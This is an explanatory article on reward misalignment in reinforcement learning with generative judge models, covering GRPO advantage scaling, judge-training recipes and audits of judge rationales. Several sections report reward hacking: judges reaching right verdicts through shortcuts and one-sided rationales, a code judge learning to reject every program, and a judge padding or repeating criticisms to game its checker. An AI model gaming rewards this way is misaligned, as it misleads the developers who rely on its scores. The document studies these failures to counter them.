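# Reward misalignment in reinforcement learning with generative judge models, and the advantage-scaling methods meant to stabilise it

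## Judge models, group-relative training, and where the reward can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own outputs. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers, or rollouts, to a prompt. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When a maths problem has a known solution, a short program can compare final answers and return the reward. No such program exists for a condolence letter or a contract summary, so developers increasingly use another language model, called a generative judge, which writes an assessment of the answers and then gives a verdict or a score.

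A judge model's verdict is only a proxy for quality. Reward misalignment is the gap between what receives a high reward and the quality developers want. Training converts the reward into an advantage, a signed weight that determines whether the weight update makes a rollout more or less likely, and how strongly. Researchers have proposed many changes to the advantage's size, its sign, or the group of rollouts it compares. "Advantage scaling" here refers to all of these changes, since the term isn't specific to one method. TheLLM-judge setting raises the question of whether they reduce misalignment or only make training run more smoothly.

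### Judges where no checker exists

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes a typical way to divide up the scoring. Rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following. Model-based verifiers score science and maths answers, and they beat a plain maths-checking script by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps. For tasks without a checkable answer, the developers use a pairwise generative judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference and outputs its confidence that the answer is better.

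Exact checkers can be unreliable, at least outside maths and code. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, on general questions, a rule-based verifier reached an ROC-AUC of 0.61 against human labels and a model-based one 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, a checker with a reference answer has a standard to compare responses against. Without one, all reward functions are proxies, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

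The older kind of learned proxy is the scalar reward model, a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Developers fit it to pairs of answers in which an annotator marked the better one, usually under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A generative judge needs no extra layer. It reads the prompt and both answers and samples text, first a rationale $c$ and then a verdict $v$:

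$$(c, v) \sim \pi(c, v \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Some judges instead work pointwise, scoring one answer at a time. Either way, the output is text, so developers can read the rationale and can sample the judge repeatedly and take a vote. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) found that a majority vote over 32 samples raised the judge's score on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, by 3.8 percentage points.

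They also tested how well the two kinds of model generalise to unfamiliar data. After training on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems, the scalar models reached about 94% accuracy on held-out pairs, and a judge that wrote rationales reached 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which came from a different source, the Bradley–Terry model fell below chance, while the judge scored 87.2%.

Scalar models still do well on some benchmarks. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter scalar model at 93.8 on RewardBench, ahead of every generative judge in its comparison. On RM-Bench, which penalises sensitivity to style, the same model scored 67.3, while the paper's own 8-billion-parameter generative judge, STEP-GRM, scored 75.7. Generative judges therefore seem somewhat more robust, but the choice between the two kinds still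 depends on the benchmark.

In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is a full sentence that names sharks, whales and dolphins. An off-the-shelf model, prompted to judge, compared the answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and picked B as more comprehensive. A second judge had been trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse texts, in this case the judge's own rationales that had led to right and wrong verdicts. Its rationale also described A as thin, but noted that the user had asked for two species and B gave three, and it correctly picked A. Both rationales read fluently, and a program can check only the final letter, not the reasoning that led to it.

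### Group-relative policy optimisation

Most of the judges and policies discussed below train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, reduces the basic policy-gradient update to the direction in weight space that makes an output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good that output was. In GRPO that number is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

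The earlier standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates advantages with a value model, a second network about as large as the policy that predicts how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the value model and compares rollouts with one another. For each prompt $q$ the algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ and scores them, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

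$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is the baseline. Every token of rollout $o_i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The algorithm then computes a term for each token $t$ of each rollout $i$:

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

It averages these terms over the $T_i$ tokens of a rollout, which gives $\bar{L}_i$, and adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to maximise the average over the group:

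$$\bar{L}_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} L_{i,t}, \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\bar{L}_1 + \dots + \bar{L}_G}{G}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled groups. The ratio

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

compares the probability of a token under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that produced the rollouts; $o_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The clip limits each update. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, raising it further earns nothing, and the same holds in reverse below $1-\varepsilon$ for a token with a negative advantage. In the original experiments the policy took only one update per batch of rollouts, so the ratio was 1 and the clip had nothing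 to do.

The last part of $L_{i,t}$, with coefficient $\beta$, penalises distance from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})} - 1$$

This quantity is zero when the two models assign the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Averaged over the policy's samples, it estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. PPO recipes usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps it in a separate term, so it never enters the advantages.

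Versions differ in detail. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a simpler form that treats each whole output as one action. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout, and it omits the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question with $\beta = 0.04$, while some judge recipes use five rollouts.

In a group of eight rollouts where seven earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.875 \times 0.125} \approx 0.331$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.125/0.331 \approx +0.38$, and the failure gets $-0.875/0.331 \approx -2.65$. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, with seven in the denominator instead of eight, gives +0.35 and −2.47.) Subtracting the mean makes the advantages sum to zero, so the one failure carries as much weight as the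 seven successes together. Dividing by the standard deviation roughly triples the centred rewards in this group, compared with doubling them in an evenly split one. If all eight rewards are identical, the centred rewards are all zero and the group contributes no gradient beyond that of the KL penalty.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the rewards are right. If the judge gave the single 0 to a good answer by mistake, training pushes the model away from that answer more strongly than it pushes it towards any other answer in the group. If one of the seven successes was a fluke, it gets the same +0.38 as the sound ones. *DeepSeekMath* notes that methods of this family rely fully on the reward signal, and that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully labelled set of reasoning steps, were wrong.

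### Judge training and training under a judge

A generative judge can sit in either of two places in this machinery, and misalignment means something different in each.

In *judge training*, the judge is the policy. The prompt contains a question and two answers, each rollout is a rationale followed by a verdict, and an existing label determines the reward. In *training under a judge*, the finished judge supplies the reward for another model, which is the policy. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on the Compass models of the e-commerce company Shopee, gives an example. When a reference answer exists, the judge compares the policy's output with it, and the output earns 1 if the judge rates it better or equal and 0 if worse.

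Developers want judge models to judge soundly, but the reward measures agreement with a label, which may be wrong. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made most of its losing answers by having a model rewrite the user's instruction into a "noisy" variant and answer that instead. The resulting label records how the pair was made, which usually but not necessarily matches which answer is better. The larger problem is that a verdict holds so little information that a random choice between two answers matches the label half the time, whereas a guess is unlikely to solve a hard maths problem. A judge can therefore be rewarded for spurious successes, in which it reaches the labelled verdict through an unsound rationale.

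When a policy is trained under a judge, misalignment is the gap between the judge's score and the real quality of the policy's answers. Reward hacking occurs when the policy exploits that gap, so that its reward rises while quality stalls or falls. To detect this, researchers need a gold evaluator, a stronger or independent measure of quality that they keep out of training. The danger is greater than when training the judge itself, because a judge cannot change the pair of answers it is given, whereas the policy writes the text being judged and can drift with each update towards whatever the judge overrates.

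*Checking the Checkers* also distinguishes verifier error from specification error in rewards from judges and rubrics, and notes that a better judge fixes only verifier error. If a rubric for medical answers omits accuracy, for example, a judge that applies it flawlessly will still reward confident but wrong answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a single pass-or-fail verdict on a complex request gives the same label to an answer that misses one requirement and an answer that misses them all. It uses a checklist instead, so an answer that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3, although this gives some reward to incomplete work.

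The classic measurement of reward hacking, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), predates generative judges. It used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. Optimising a policy against a proxy kept raising the proxy's reward, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the effect. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be sensitive to settings.

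Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how far a policy can safely move from its starting point with a given amount of preference data. In their model the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. Squaring the number of comparisons therefore only doubles the divergence they can support. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted the formula closely. Both studies used scalar proxies, so neither establishes how quickly a policy uses up the useful signal from a judge that reasons in writing.

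### The 2025 recipe for training judges

Developers first made judges by prompting ordinary chat models, and later by supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. According to the overview in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), they then turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, inspired by the success of reasoning models. This method treats judging as a task with a known answer. Once a pair of responses has a label, a program can easily check the judge's verdict against it. Two projects from 2025 used this approach: Meta's J1 and the National University of Singapore's JudgeLRM (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

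| | JudgeLRM | J1 (main version) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3B and 7B | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Training labels | GPT-4 scores from the JudgeLM dataset | 22,000 synthetic pairs, from chat and maths prompts |
| Output | rationale, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer | rationale, then A or B |
| Verdict reward | +2.0 for the right winner, −1.5 otherwise | 1 for the right winner, 0 otherwise |
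| Format reward | from +1.0 down to −1.0 | tried without benefit |
| Answer order | measured after training | both orders in every batch |

JudgeLRM adds two smaller rewards to those in the table. The judge gets 1.0 if both scores match the labelled scores exactly, or 0.6 if it picks the right winner and its scores are off by no more than 2 points in total. It gets another 0.2 if it picks the right winner and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as the labelled gap, which creates a small but odd incentive to exaggerate. A perfect judgement thus receives 4.2. The total still depends mostly on picking the right winner, since a well-formed judgement with otherwise poor scores receives at least 3.0 if the winner is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The extra rewards did help, though. Without them, the 7B model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.05 to 70.36 on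 PandaLM, a test set with human labels. Adding a bonus for longer rationales also lowered it, to 71.34.

J1's reward is simpler still, and the paper tests several additions to it. A format reward for placing the rationale inside the right tags lowered the 8B judge's RM-Bench score from 73.4 to 71.8 and had little effect on other benchmarks. With a negative reward for wrong verdicts, the score fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on FollowBenchEval but rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench. However, GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant shift or positive scaling of the rewards, so giving −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict leaves every advantage unchanged. Unless outputs without a readable verdict received a third value, or the training code departed from the standard formula, the two runs had the same learning signal and the differences are noise. FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs, so the 6.3-point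 drop amounts to about 13 pairs.

Later judges have scored slightly higher than J1 and JudgeLRM. Chen and colleagues report that STEP-GRM, which adds rewards for intermediate judgements, averages 81.5 across RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 79.6 for J1 and 78.3 for a version of JudgeLRM. All three models have about 8 billion parameters.

The remaining component addresses position bias, the tendency of a pairwise judge to change its verdict when the two answers swap places. JudgeLRM's reward does not account for this bias, but training still reduced it: the 7B judge gave the same verdict in both orders 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for an untrained model of the same family. Whitehouse and colleagues target the bias directly. Their main version trains on both orders of each pair, and a variant gives a reward of 1 only when the judge picks the right winner in both. For the 8B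 judge on PPE Correctness, a benchmark built from tasks with checkable answers, the variant cut the share of flipped verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. A pointwise J1, which evaluates one answer at a time and so cannot have a position bias, did better than either pairwise version, with 53.8% correct and 9.4% ties.

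Requiring agreement across orders also lowers the expected reward from guessing, since two independent coin flips both match the label only a quarter of the time. It does not prevent other shortcuts, such as always picking the longer answer. A judge that does this gives the same verdict in both orders and receives the full reward whenever the longer answer is labelled as better.

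## Audits of trained judges: correct verdicts reached by unsound reasoning

A judge choosing between two answers can earn its verdict reward by luck. Suppose it reasons soundly and reaches the labelled verdict in 30% of its rollouts, and guesses in the other 70%. Half the guesses match the label, so 65% of all rollouts earn the reward. The correct guesses are spurious successes, and they make up 54% of the rewarded rollouts (35/65).

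The same calculation works for any mixture of sound reasoning and guessing. If a share $s$ of rollouts is sound and the rest are guesses, the judge's accuracy is $a = (1+s)/2$. Lucky guesses are as common as unlucky ones, so the spurious share of its correct verdicts is

$$\frac{(1-s)/2}{(1+s)/2} = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

At 75% accuracy this comes to a third, and at 90% to a ninth.

Guessing alone is a fairly mild problem, because training still favours sound reasoning on average. In the 30% example, GRPO gives each correct verdict an advantage of about +0.73 and each wrong one about −1.36, so a guess averages −0.31 while a sound rollout always gets +0.73. Lucky guesses do add a lot of noise. Shortcuts are a worse problem, because if picking the longer answer matches the labels as often as careful comparison does, both earn the same average advantage, and the shortcut takes less work. Researchers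 can't tell the two apart from accuracy figures, so they have to read the rationales.

### Comparing rationales with a reference

Three papers from early 2026 audit the reasoning of trained judges on a large scale. All three use HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs for which expert annotators explained their choices in writing.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* assesses judges' critiques against human annotators' explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with the human one, and a critique counted as flawed if the two had too little in common. By this measure, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. On MATH-500, a set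 of maths problems, the same kind of check found very few right answers with invalid working.

In one of the paper's examples, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge called both answers factually correct and preferred A for its structure. The annotator also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors. A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both judgements.

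Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a finer measure, which they call rationale consistency. GPT-5 split each annotator's explanation into separate points and dropped the vague ones, and the researchers kept pairs with three to seven points. The judge then lists its five most important reasons, and another model matches those reasons to the human points, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Over $N$ pairs,

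$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

where $H_k$ is the number of human points for pair $k$ and $S_k$ is the highest total score that any matching achieves. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad remark can't collect credit for several.

In one pair, a user asked for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators made four points, including that answer A omitted the product's name and exceeded the limit. The rationale from OpenAI's o3 included three of the four. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer, but its rationale included none of them. It listed answer B's emoji and clear labels as strengths and noted that B's heading mentioned the character limit, but it didn't include a character count. Across the test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

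Even the best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human points. That doesn't mean that 60% of their reasoning was unsound. A judge that finds a decisive error the annotators overlooked gets no credit for it, and annotators don't write down everything they notice. The measure is more useful for comparing models, or one model before and after training. (Wang and colleagues also describe right verdicts with wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment". Their experiments don't test for any intent to deceive.)

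*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured spurious correctness, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationales fail a check against a reference rationale. For each pair in the benchmarks HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference and then checked whether the judge's rationale included the same decisive factors.

Two of the judges they tested were Qwen3-14B, a general model prompted to judge, and RRM-32B, a specialised judge trained by reinforcement learning. On HelpSteer3 their accuracies were almost equal, at 74.1% and 74.7%, but their spurious correctness was 40.0% and 59.0%, compared with the 35% and 34% that the guessing formula predicts. On RewardBench 2 their spurious correctness was 20.1% and 36.7%, compared with predictions of about 14% and 13%. Luck therefore comes fairly close to explaining Qwen3-14B's rate on HelpSteer3,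 but falls far short of explaining RRM-32B's rate on either benchmark. Either RRM-32B relied on shortcuts that happened to agree with the labels, or the checker rejected many acceptable rationales and did so much more often for RRM-32B than for Qwen3-14B. The first explanation seems likelier.

### What verdict-only training does to the rationale

If these gaps reflect weak starting models, more training on verdicts might close them. Two of the papers tested this by training the same model with and without a reward for the rationale. All figures below are percentages on HelpSteer3 pairs.

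| | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and rationale reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency (higher is better) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Spurious correctness, 14B judge (lower is better) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Spurious correctness, 8B judge (lower is better) | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |

Verdict-only training made the rationales worse in two of the three rows. On a separate creative-writing test with different annotators, Wang and colleagues found a larger fall in rationale consistency, from 23.9% to 16.8%. Their two runs had nearly identical verdict rewards throughout training, so the decline was not visible in the reward curve.

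They also had DeepSeek-R1 label each reason in the rationales for common flaws. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% after verdict-only training. Reasons that only mentioned style also became more common, as did claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the two answers. Wang and colleagues describe a judge that stops doing laborious checks and keeps using whichever easier cues still earn the reward. One-sided praise fits that description, since it is what a judge would write if it had picked the winner first.

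The R-Align results are less uniform. The 14B judge got worse on all three benchmarks, by 7 to 9 percentage points, while the 8B judge improved slightly on one and declined slightly on the other two. Lai and colleagues trained with PPO rather than GRPO, so the deterioration isn't specific to how GRPO computes advantages. It can arise wherever the reward depends only on the verdict.

### Rewarding the rationale as well

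All three papers respond by changing the reward but not the formula that turns rewards into advantages. They differ in how they treat a correct verdict with a bad rationale.

R-Align has the strictest rule. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and a second model accepts its rationale, and 0 otherwise, so a spurious success earns no more than a wrong verdict. The method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, called RM-NLHF, keeps the basic reward of 1 for a right verdict and adds a bonus of up to 1 if the critique is similar enough to the human one. Returning to the judge that is sound in 30% of its rollouts, GRPO's formula would produce these advantages under each rule, with the bonus set to its maximum:

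| Reward rule | Right verdict, sound rationale (30%) | Right verdict, unsound rationale (35%) | Wrong verdict (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.73 | +0.73 | −1.36 |
| Verdict plus rationale bonus | +1.30 | +0.06 | −1.18 |
| Both required | +1.53 | −0.65 | −0.65 |

In this mixture, the bonus makes a correct verdict with a poor explanation roughly neutral in training. Requiring both a correct verdict and a sound explanation makes training discourage such responses, but the judge then no longer learns that they are better than wrong verdicts.

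Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a graded score for the rationale, called average precision. It rewards the judge for matching more of the human points and for putting the matching reasons first. If annotators made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is $(1/1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. If the second and third match instead, it is $(1/2 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.29$. They also tried rewarding the rationale alone, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. (R1-Reward, a judge for images and text, has a separate reward for keeping the two consistent.)

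The next table compares each method with verdict-only training. The judge figures are average accuracies on each paper's own benchmarks, so figures from different papers can't be compared. The last column describes policies trained using the finished judges.

| Judge | Accuracy, verdict reward only | Accuracy, with rationale reward | Policy trained under the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, 7B | 61.6 | 63.4 | won 52.3% of comparisons with the verdict-only policy, lost 39.4% |
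| Rationale consistency, 14B | 76.8 | 82.9 | none |
| Rationale consistency, 30B | 80.3 | 84.6 | hard prompts 19.1 → 21.2, creative writing 62.0 → 69.1 |
| R-Align, 8B | 75.3 | 75.5 | average of eight benchmarks 57.6 → 59.7 |
| R-Align, 14B | 76.4 | 78.0 | average of eight benchmarks 59.4 → 61.7 |

(The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8 for its own judge, but the seven benchmark scores in that row average 63.4. The gain over verdict-only training is therefore about 1.9 points and not 3.2.)

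The rationale reward raised average accuracy in every case, though the change for the 8B R-Align judge is too small to mean much. The largest gains were on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning. The 14B judge trained by Wang and colleagues rose from 70.0% to 79.1% on that benchmark. This may be because a judge has to check facts and code to do well on such pairs, and gains less from style cues.

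The results for policies are also consistent in direction, but the evidence is weaker. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the confidence intervals for hard prompts overlap, and only the creative-writing gain is clear. The RM-NLHF policy's lead depended heavily on which model judged the comparison. It was 23 percentage points under Gemini 3 Pro and between 5 and 6 under Qwen3-max-thinking and Kimi K2.5. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers than its rival, so a bias toward longer answers in the evaluating models probably doesn't explain the lead.

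Another comparison in the R-Align experiment may matter more. Lai and colleagues also trained policies under Qwen3 models that were prompted to judge but had no judge training. These policies averaged 58.1 with the 8B judge and 59.1 with the 14B judge. With verdict-only judge training, the averages were 57.6 and 59.4, which is little or no improvement. All of the benefit from judge training came from the rationale reward. That benefit was uneven. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy trained under the 8B R-Align judge scored 26.9, compared with 30.3 for its verdict-only counterpart and 32.0 before any training.

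RM-NLHF also did better than the verdict-only judge at selecting answers without training a policy. A 7B model passed 77.1% of the programming problems in HumanEval+ on its own. When the verdict-only judge picked the best of eight attempts, the pass rate fell to 75.0%, slightly worse than a random pick. When the RM-NLHF judge picked, it rose to 86.0%.

### Who checks the checking model

A rationale reward needs a second model to assess the rationale, and that model can be wrong too. The simplest design is to ask it directly whether a critique is correct. On 49 hand-labelled cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%, which is far worse than a coin flip. When the models instead compared the main points of the critique with those of a human critique, the figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. Checking a rationale against a reference is evidently much easier than judging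 it without one. The sample is small enough that each case counts for two percentage points, but the gap is much larger than that.

Wang and colleagues computed rationale consistency with two checking models, DeepSeek-R1 and a fairly weak model without extended reasoning, and the scores agreed almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.983$). This also shows that the matching is reliable, but the human points could still be incomplete, and no choice of checking model can fix that.

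Human references are also scarce. Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs for RM-NLHF had human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained another model to predict the reward that comparison with a human critique would have produced. This predictor became less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training, so they kept updating it on the pairs with human critiques. A simpler method, which used the rationale bonus for some pairs and only a verdict reward for the others, did worse than using verdict rewards for every pair. The full method made each training step 26% longer for the 7B judge and 17% longer for the 32B judge, even with rewards computed in parallel with rollout sampling.

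Lai and colleagues avoided the shortage by having Gemini 3 Pro write the references. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, the prompt identified the winning answer and instructed Gemini to explain why it had won. Without the label, Gemini agreed with PPE-Preference on only 62.7% of pairs, so for more than a third of that benchmark it was justifying a verdict it wouldn't have reached by itself. That comes close to the post-hoc rationalising that the method is meant to remove. The HelpSteer3 references are better grounded, since Gemini summarised three annotators' comments.

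Gemini also graded the rationales, including its own, and its rate of spurious correctness was only 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and below 2% on the other two benchmarks. These figures are weak evidence about its reasoning, because a model is likely to agree with itself about which factors are decisive. The measured rate also depends heavily on the method. For the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, R-Align reports a rate of 12.4% on HelpSteer3, less than half the 26.1% found by comparing the model's critiques with human ones.

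Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's grading with human ratings on 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B, and Gemini reached an F1 score of 0.90. Even a checker that accepted every rationale could get a fairly high F1 score here. It would score 0.75 if accepted rationales are the positive class and about 60% of these rationales were sound, as Gemini's own grading of this judge suggests. Gemini was too expensive to use during training, so GPT-OSS-120B took its place. Measured against Gemini's grading on RewardBench 2, GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 score of 0.91, but about 80% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts there had acceptable rationales, so accepting everything would score 0.89. Its scores on the other two benchmarks were lower, around 0.84, but exceeded the accept-everything score for those benchmarks by a wider margin.

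A judge under training can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the checker. The RM-NLHF researchers first scored critiques by recall, the share of human points that the critique covered, and the judge learned to produce very long lists of criticisms. After they switched to F1, which also penalises irrelevant points, the judge began repeating the same criticism late in training. Its rationale reward rose while its verdict reward fell. They fixed this by telling the checking model to look for repetition first. Both exploits were easy to spot, but subtler ones might not be.

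None of these checks can establish whether the rationale produced the verdict. A judge could pick an answer because it is longer and then write a sound case for it. The judge would receive the full rationale reward whenever the longer answer was also the better one.

### Unbalanced labels

Pairwise judges have some protection against the crudest shortcut, giving the same verdict every time. If training shows each pair in both orders, as in J1, always choosing A or always choosing B is correct only half the time. Judges that assess one item at a time lack this protection when most items belong to one class.

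In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Arbiter to decide whether programs written for programming contests are correct. Arbiter can write and run its own tests before it answers. Of the 20,000 programs in the training pool, 85% were faulty, so a judge that rejected every program would be right 85% of the time. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the training reward rose while accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Average tool calls per rollout fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of rollouts with no tool calls rose from 45% to over 70%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to reject every program.

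Their replacement reward pays for evidence. To reject a program, the judge submits a short script that generates a test input, and the reward has several parts:

- 0.05 for a correct rejection
- 0.05 if the script runs
- 0.10 if the input is legal under the problem's rules
- 0.75 if the input makes the program fail
- 0.05 for naming the right type of failure

A correct acceptance earns 1.00, since no single test can prove a program correct. On this pool, rejecting everything without evidence earns about 0.04 per program and accepting everything earns 0.15, so neither habit is well rewarded. After training with this reward, the judge's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 87.4% on a new benchmark in which a third of the programs are correct. The share of faulty programs that the judge could break, across this benchmark and an older one, rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. Both comparisons are with the same model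 before training, not with the verdict-only run.

Arbiter's checker is a program that executes code, so most of the doubts about using models as checkers don't apply. The checker also exposed errors in the labels. One contest submission had passed all the official tests, but Arbiter found a loop whose running time grew with the square of the largest group in the input. It built an input with 200,000 identical entries, which forced 40 billion steps and exceeded the time limit. Training does not reward the written diagnosis for being correct, so Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers audit 400 diagnoses, and 83% were correct. Among the diagnoses that came with a test input, the input made the program fail for 71.6% of the correct ones and 10.3% of the rest. Evidence that a program can check was therefore a good proxy for sound reasoning, though few tasks outside code offer anything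 similar.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, encountered the same problem with a judge that assesses individual steps in maths solutions. To label a step, they had a model complete the solution several times from that point. Under the simplest rule, a step counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer, and 70.2% of steps passed this lenient standard. In early experiments the judge degenerated, because it could score highly by answering "correct" most of the time. Xiong and colleagues discarded steps from the larger class until there were equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, and describe this as essential for stable training.

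Balancing lowers the success rate of a constant answer from 70% to 50%, but it has no effect on shortcuts that depend on the content, such as accepting any step that contains an equation. Arbiter's evidence requirement guards against more of these shortcuts, but it costs more to run and only works on tasks where failures can be demonstrated.

### Checking the parts of a judgement

Two papers from November 2026 split the judge's rationale into parts and supervise each part separately. They share a first author and use the same four preference datasets, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

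STEP-GRM, by Chen and colleagues, lists criteria for a pair of answers, compares the answers on each criterion (A, B or a tie) and then gives a final verdict. A judge that has already settled on A can award A every criterion. To prevent this, a second model, called a probe, compares the answers on one criterion at a time. It receives the question, the two answers and that criterion, but none of the judge's verdicts, and its weights are frozen so that it can't drift along with the judge. In addition to its verdict reward, the judge receives a reward for the share of criteria on which it agrees with the probe. A separate training term uses reference lists of criteria to teach the judge which criteria matter.

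On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised the judge's overall accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The full method reached 76.7% overall and 65.8% on individual criteria. Without the probe's reward, criterion-level accuracy dropped to 56.5%, so the probe accounts for most of the criterion-level gain. A 4-billion-parameter probe trained for the task worked as well as an 8-billion-parameter one and better than an untrained 32-billion-parameter model.

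*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two answers, mark each as material or immaterial, and derive its criteria from the material ones. Length and formatting are normally immaterial. The full reward is the verdict reward multiplied by the share of reference differences that the judge found. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 10.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after verdict-only reinforcement learning and 4.6% with the full reward. Verdict-only training also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%, while raising it on the easier RewardBench. With the full reward, RM-Bench accuracy was 76.1%. These rates of spurious correctness are much lower than R-Align's, but a model wrote the reference differences, and the judge had first learned from structured judgements by a large Qwen model.

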